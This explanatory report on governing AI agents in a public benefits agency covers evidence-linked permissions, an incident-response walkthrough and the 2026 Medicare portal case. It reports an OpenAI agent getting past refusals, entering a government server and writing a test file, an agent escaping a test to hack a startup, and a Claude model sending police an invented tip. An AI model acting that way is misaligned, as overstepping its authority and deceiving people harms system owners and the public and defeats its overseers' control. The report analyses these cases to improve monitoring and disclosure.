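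Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warns that vendors may change an AI tool significantly after its adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start, TechTarget reports. Utah's contract with Nolla partly addresses this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires any amendment to the company's agreed proposal to be in writing and signed by all parties, but this covers only changes people know about.

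Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that software adjust an agent's authority as the evidence for it changes. The central distinction is between evidence that is valid, meaning genuine and in date, and evidence that applies to present conditions. Take the agency's installation of version 7.0 of its address checker on 9 November:

1. The software looks up which test results depended on the old checker. They are still genuine, but they describe a system the agency no longer runs.
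2. The claim that the agent records addresses accurately loses its support.
3. A policy that officials wrote in advance converts the lost claim into a smaller permission. The agent may propose changes but not make them.
4. The agent's authority gets a new version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. The record system refuses any queued change that carries the old number.
5. When new tests pass, the permission can grow back, but never beyond the ceiling officials set.

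The agency could keep the link between permission and evidence in a short record:

```
permission      change ordinary addresses, up to 200 a day
evidence        test 14: 3,000 real letters, 1.1% wrong
applies to      model 4.2, instructions 31, scanner 3.1, checker 6.4
lapses          when any of these changes, or on 1 March 2027
falls back to   propose only
```

With this record, the agent would have lost its permission on the day the new checker arrived. A new test of 300 random letters would probably have missed the slash fault, but one of 3,000 would probably have included it. The agency can keep old letters with confirmed answers and run them through the closed copy overnight, which takes almost no staff time.

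An agent's authority can also shrink when its operating conditions change, even if the agent itself has not. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets and then meets a severe disruption. For the agency, the equivalent might be a merger that brings in 300,000 claimants whose records use a different format. The old tests still apply to existing claimants, so only the new claimants' letters need to go to caseworkers.

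If an update returns the agent to making proposals, caseworkers have to review its full load again. An agency may put off updates, including security fixes, to avoid that work. It can prevent most of the disruption by testing the new version in the closed copy while the old one keeps working, and switching only after the tests are finished. An urgent security fix can't wait for those tests, so the agency would have to accept the extra work or a backlog for a few days.

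So far the evidence for Shajari's system comes from one trading prototype connected to a simulated broker. In scripted scenarios, the prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as evidence changed, left it unchanged when a change didn't matter, and rejected orders approved under an old epoch. Shajari tested no other field and doesn't claim that the system prevents harmful behaviour in general. The tests also didn't cover the stronger protection needed when authority shrinks at the moment an action goes through, a gap that commit-time authorization addresses.

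Shajari acknowledges that most of the parts are older than the proposal, and the principle seems sound for a benefits agency even without the software. Its weak point is that somebody has to list what each test depended on, and the system has to detect when any of it changes. If officials had left the address checker off the list, the permission would have stayed in force while the flat numbers disappeared. The agency should therefore require its supplier to announce every model change in advance, and should itself rerun a few hundred stored letters each week to catch unannounced changes.

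## Stopping, investigating and reporting an incident

If the weekly rerun of stored letters reveals a fault, the agent may have been making the same mistake on live records for days. The agency first has to revoke the tokens of the agent and any sub-agents and halt queued actions, because the damage grows with every letter the agent processes. It has to preserve the logs before repairing anything, because repairs can overwrite the evidence. It also has to find the affected people, reverse the changes and notify everyone who needs to know.

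### A morning of wrong addresses

Suppose the letters agent now hands each ordinary address change to a second agent, the address agent, which updates the record. At 9 a.m. one day, the scanner jams. After it restarts, it sometimes joins the first page of one letter to the second page of another. The first page has a claim number and a date of birth, so the matching program finds a real claimant. The second page has a real address, so the address checker accepts it, even though it belongs to a different claimant.

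At 10:20 the agents reach their limit of 200 changes and wait while a caseworker compares 20 of them with the letters. By 11:00 she has found three in which the signature doesn't match the name on the first page. Meanwhile the letters agent has gone on reading the post, and 100 more changes are waiting. The duty officer and her colleagues then work through the steps:

1. She suspends both agents in the register and cancels every token that names either of them anywhere in its delegation chain. If she cancelled only the letters agent's tokens, the address agent could still work through the queue. The cancellation takes effect at once only if the record system checks for cancelled tokens on every call.
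2. She halts the 100 waiting changes, any calls the application is due to retry, and that day's post to all 200 claimants. Staff hold the changes instead of deleting them, because most of them are correct.
3. Staff suspend routine deletion and copy the logs, the scanned images, the queue and the version number of every program. They also set aside the paper letters. All this happens before an engineer resets the scanner.
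4. Caseworkers find out whose records are wrong and whose information may have reached a stranger.
5. They correct the records under their own logins, since the agents no longer have access.
6. The agency tells the affected claimants, the data protection regulator and the supplier of any faulty component.

Three errors in a sample of 20 suggest about 30 among the 200 changes, but with such a small sample the true number could be below 10 or as high as 70. Caseworkers therefore need to check all 300 letters, including those in the queue. At two minutes a letter, this takes ten people an hour. Suppose they find 31 wrong changes. Each can affect two claimants, because the first claimant's post would go to the second's home, and the second's own move may never be recorded. Staff should also check some changes from before nine, in case the scanner was already failing.

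Undoing the whole batch would make things worse. It would cancel 169 correct changes and restore old addresses for the other 31 claimants, who have moved. Caseworkers need to enter the right addresses for those 31 claimants from their paper letters. Before changing each record, they should check that it is still as the agent left it, because the claimant may already have corrected it by phone.

If a letter has already gone out, or a claimant has signed in and seen someone else's address, staff should phone the people at risk before finishing the count. They should check the automatic notices to old addresses just as urgently, because any that quote a wrong new address reveal to a claimant where a stranger lives.

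Notification is last on the list, but the time limit for it may start much earlier. Under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation generally must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The agency can send what it knows and add the final count later.

While the agents are off, 1,200 letters still arrive each day, and staff need 200 hours to process each day's letters by hand. This creates pressure to restart the agents early or not to stop them at all. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, advises boards to accept that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable while staff fix flaws. The benefits agency's board could accept similar interruptions to its agents' work, so that the duty officer can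 stop them without asking anyone. Staff should restart the agents only after finding the cause and testing the repair in the closed copy. At first, the restarted agents should only make proposals.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An agency can revoke tokens only from agents it has enrolled. In June 2026 an agent that no Australian public body had approved got into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

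OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. This portal, run by Services Australia, lets anyone produce tables on subjects such as medical benefits and prescriptions.

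OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

| What the agent did | What OpenAI found no evidence of |
|---|---|
| Retrieved public and non-public data | Access to patients' records or other personal information |
| Read parts of internal program files and settings | Access to passwords or other credentials |
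| Obtained a list of files | Deleted data |
| Created a small test file and read it back | Lasting access to the server |

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. Investigations were still under way at the time.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. They began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day, when the matter also reached the national cyber security centre. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety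 Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody had recorded the breach, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from the second day, staff at Services Australia |

*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. The table supports this criticism, because 83 of the 92 days passed before Services Australia received anything. But more than half of the delay came before OpenAI recorded the breach, so even with a quicker email, the agent's activity would still have gone unnoticed for almost eight weeks.

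### Was it a hack?

On 24 September Albanese said the agent had got around repeated refusals, reached non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI's first statement mentioned only "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out this difference and called the claim that the agent wrote files the least independently supported part of the story.

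Stronger doubts emerged the next day. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Alexander Martin, 2026) describes archived copies showing that the portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also allowed guests, and the site's code sent visitors to an endpoint that required no credentials. The same code may have published the internal file names, and the files on the server may have been temporary images of charts. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense and that he couldn't see why an agent reading a website deserved so much attention.

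At that stage neither OpenAI nor the government had explained what the agent did. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". Its email of 10 September, which ABC News later obtained, gave the missing details of the instructions, settings and test file.

The email makes the innocent explanation much weaker. A chart image could account for an unexplained file on the server, but not for a test file that the agent created and then read back. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to exaggerate what its own agent had done. But the archived code shows that the agent didn't need to get past a login to reach the reporting service. Both accounts can be true if the site was open to anyone and the agent used it in a way its owner never intended.

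The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, treats the breach as a real cyber incident but concludes that its immediate effects mattered less than the gaps it exposed in Australia's preparation. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, but Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether that was because it had committed no offence.

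### What permissions could have prevented

Services Australia had no token to narrow or revoke, so it could only repair the site, block the caller or take the portal offline. The useful limits were therefore those on the portal's own software and on OpenAI's agent.

The portal only needed to produce tables from a fixed set of choices. If its software had been able to read only published statistics and write only temporary charts, an agent that took control of it would have found little that wasn't already public. This restriction would have applied least privilege to the server instead of the caller. A rate limit would have been a weaker defence, since a single successful request can be enough.

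Old systems make such limits harder to maintain. The portal still used the web address of a department that had changed its name in 2020. After the breach, the Australian government ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). PM&C also wants agencies to replace old technology and put fewer systems on the public internet.

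OpenAI had more control, because it chose the agent's tools and ran the software around the model. A list of approved websites might have kept the agent away from unrelated sites, but a sensible list for research on medical spending would have included the Medicare statistics portal. A rule about what the agent may do after a refusal would have been more useful. If a site blocks a request for non-public data, software outside the model can end that line of research and ask a person. That software could still miss a harmful instruction inside a seemingly ordinary request for a table, so OpenAI also needed to monitor the agent while it worked. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Coker, argues that organisations without dedicated monitoring should assume they can't see what their agents do either.

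The slow report had a less obvious cause. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company generally reports flaws in other people's software through whatever channel the owner provides. Services Australia's public inbox was one such channel. But the policy covers flaws that OpenAI finds and has no procedure for cases where an agent has already used one.

The inbox had the same gap. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells people to report cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate instead. The agency promises to acknowledge a report within five business days and to reply within 21 if staff confirm the risk. The flaw was confirmed three business days after the email, which was fast by that standard. The email didn't go to the agency's security operations centre, which worked around the clock.

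The invented agency could avoid this by asking on its reporting form whether a person or an AI agent has already used the flaw. A "yes" would alert the duty officer at once, at any hour. Staff can test the form by sending a dummy report late on a Friday. They should also rehearse the response, one of the urgent steps that cyber agencies from five countries recommend in Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*.

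In 2024 the national auditor found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). That audit came two years before the breach and doesn't show what caused the delay in September.

### Which duties are law in Australia?

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the full report at first and released it later. Several recommendations ask the government only to "consider" or "explore" a measure, so accepting them commits it to little. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date.

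| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies must report safety incidents by a deadline | Under consideration (recommendation 3) |
| Protection for companies that report incidents and near misses | Departments are exploring options (recommendation 4) |
| A crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Departments are considering options (recommendation 8) |
| An AI safety regulator that can impose penalties | Announced, with legislation planned for 2027 |
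| Notice to people after a serious leak of personal information | Already law, but it probably didn't apply here because there is no evidence of such a leak |

The planned law would go beyond reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties the government is considering, including keeping security controls throughout development, managing serious risks and letting outsiders evaluate models. The AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

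If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. This would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and a company could postpone the deadline by not looking for incidents. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents, which the proposed security controls might provide.

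Recommendations 4 and 8 are also in tension. A company that promptly reports its agent's misconduct could give prosecutors the evidence for a "failure to prevent" charge. PM&C's model for protecting such reports is Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what authorities may do with information that companies give them about cyber incidents. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that fines barely affect them. Parliament could combine this protection with criminal liability by protecting the contents of a prompt report, letting prosecutors use evidence they find elsewhere, and punishing late reports separately.

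PM&C found that the government's incident procedures work well for malicious attacks but weren't designed for an agent that breaks in while doing a research task. Officials weren't sure whether the case was new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. PM&C wants technical agencies to share information sooner with the National Cyber Security Coordinator. It would help if the benefits agency required any report of an outside agent acting without permission to go to the head of the agency the same day, even if the damage looks small.

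### Other agents in outside systems

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents. In July OpenAI revealed that an agent had left a test, reached the open web and hacked a startup, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The startup was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, also traced attacks in May and June on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a university library in New Mexico and the website Data USA. They linked the attacks to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI, and said the agents had been doing routine searches for data. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

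By early October OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government website. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and promised to tell any further victims "promptly and directly", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports. At the same hearing Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems, but it couldn't rule this out for customers whose data it doesn't keep.

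PM&C refers to similar incidents outside Australia that both companies have disclosed. Three days after the hearing, Anthropic revealed that during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model used a public tip form, so access controls wouldn't have stopped it.

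These disclosures don't show how often such incidents occur. OpenAI found the Medicare breach among billions of runs, so incidents could be very rare per run and still affect many organisations. In September the company expected its review to take months, so other public bodies may still receive emails about agents' actions in June.
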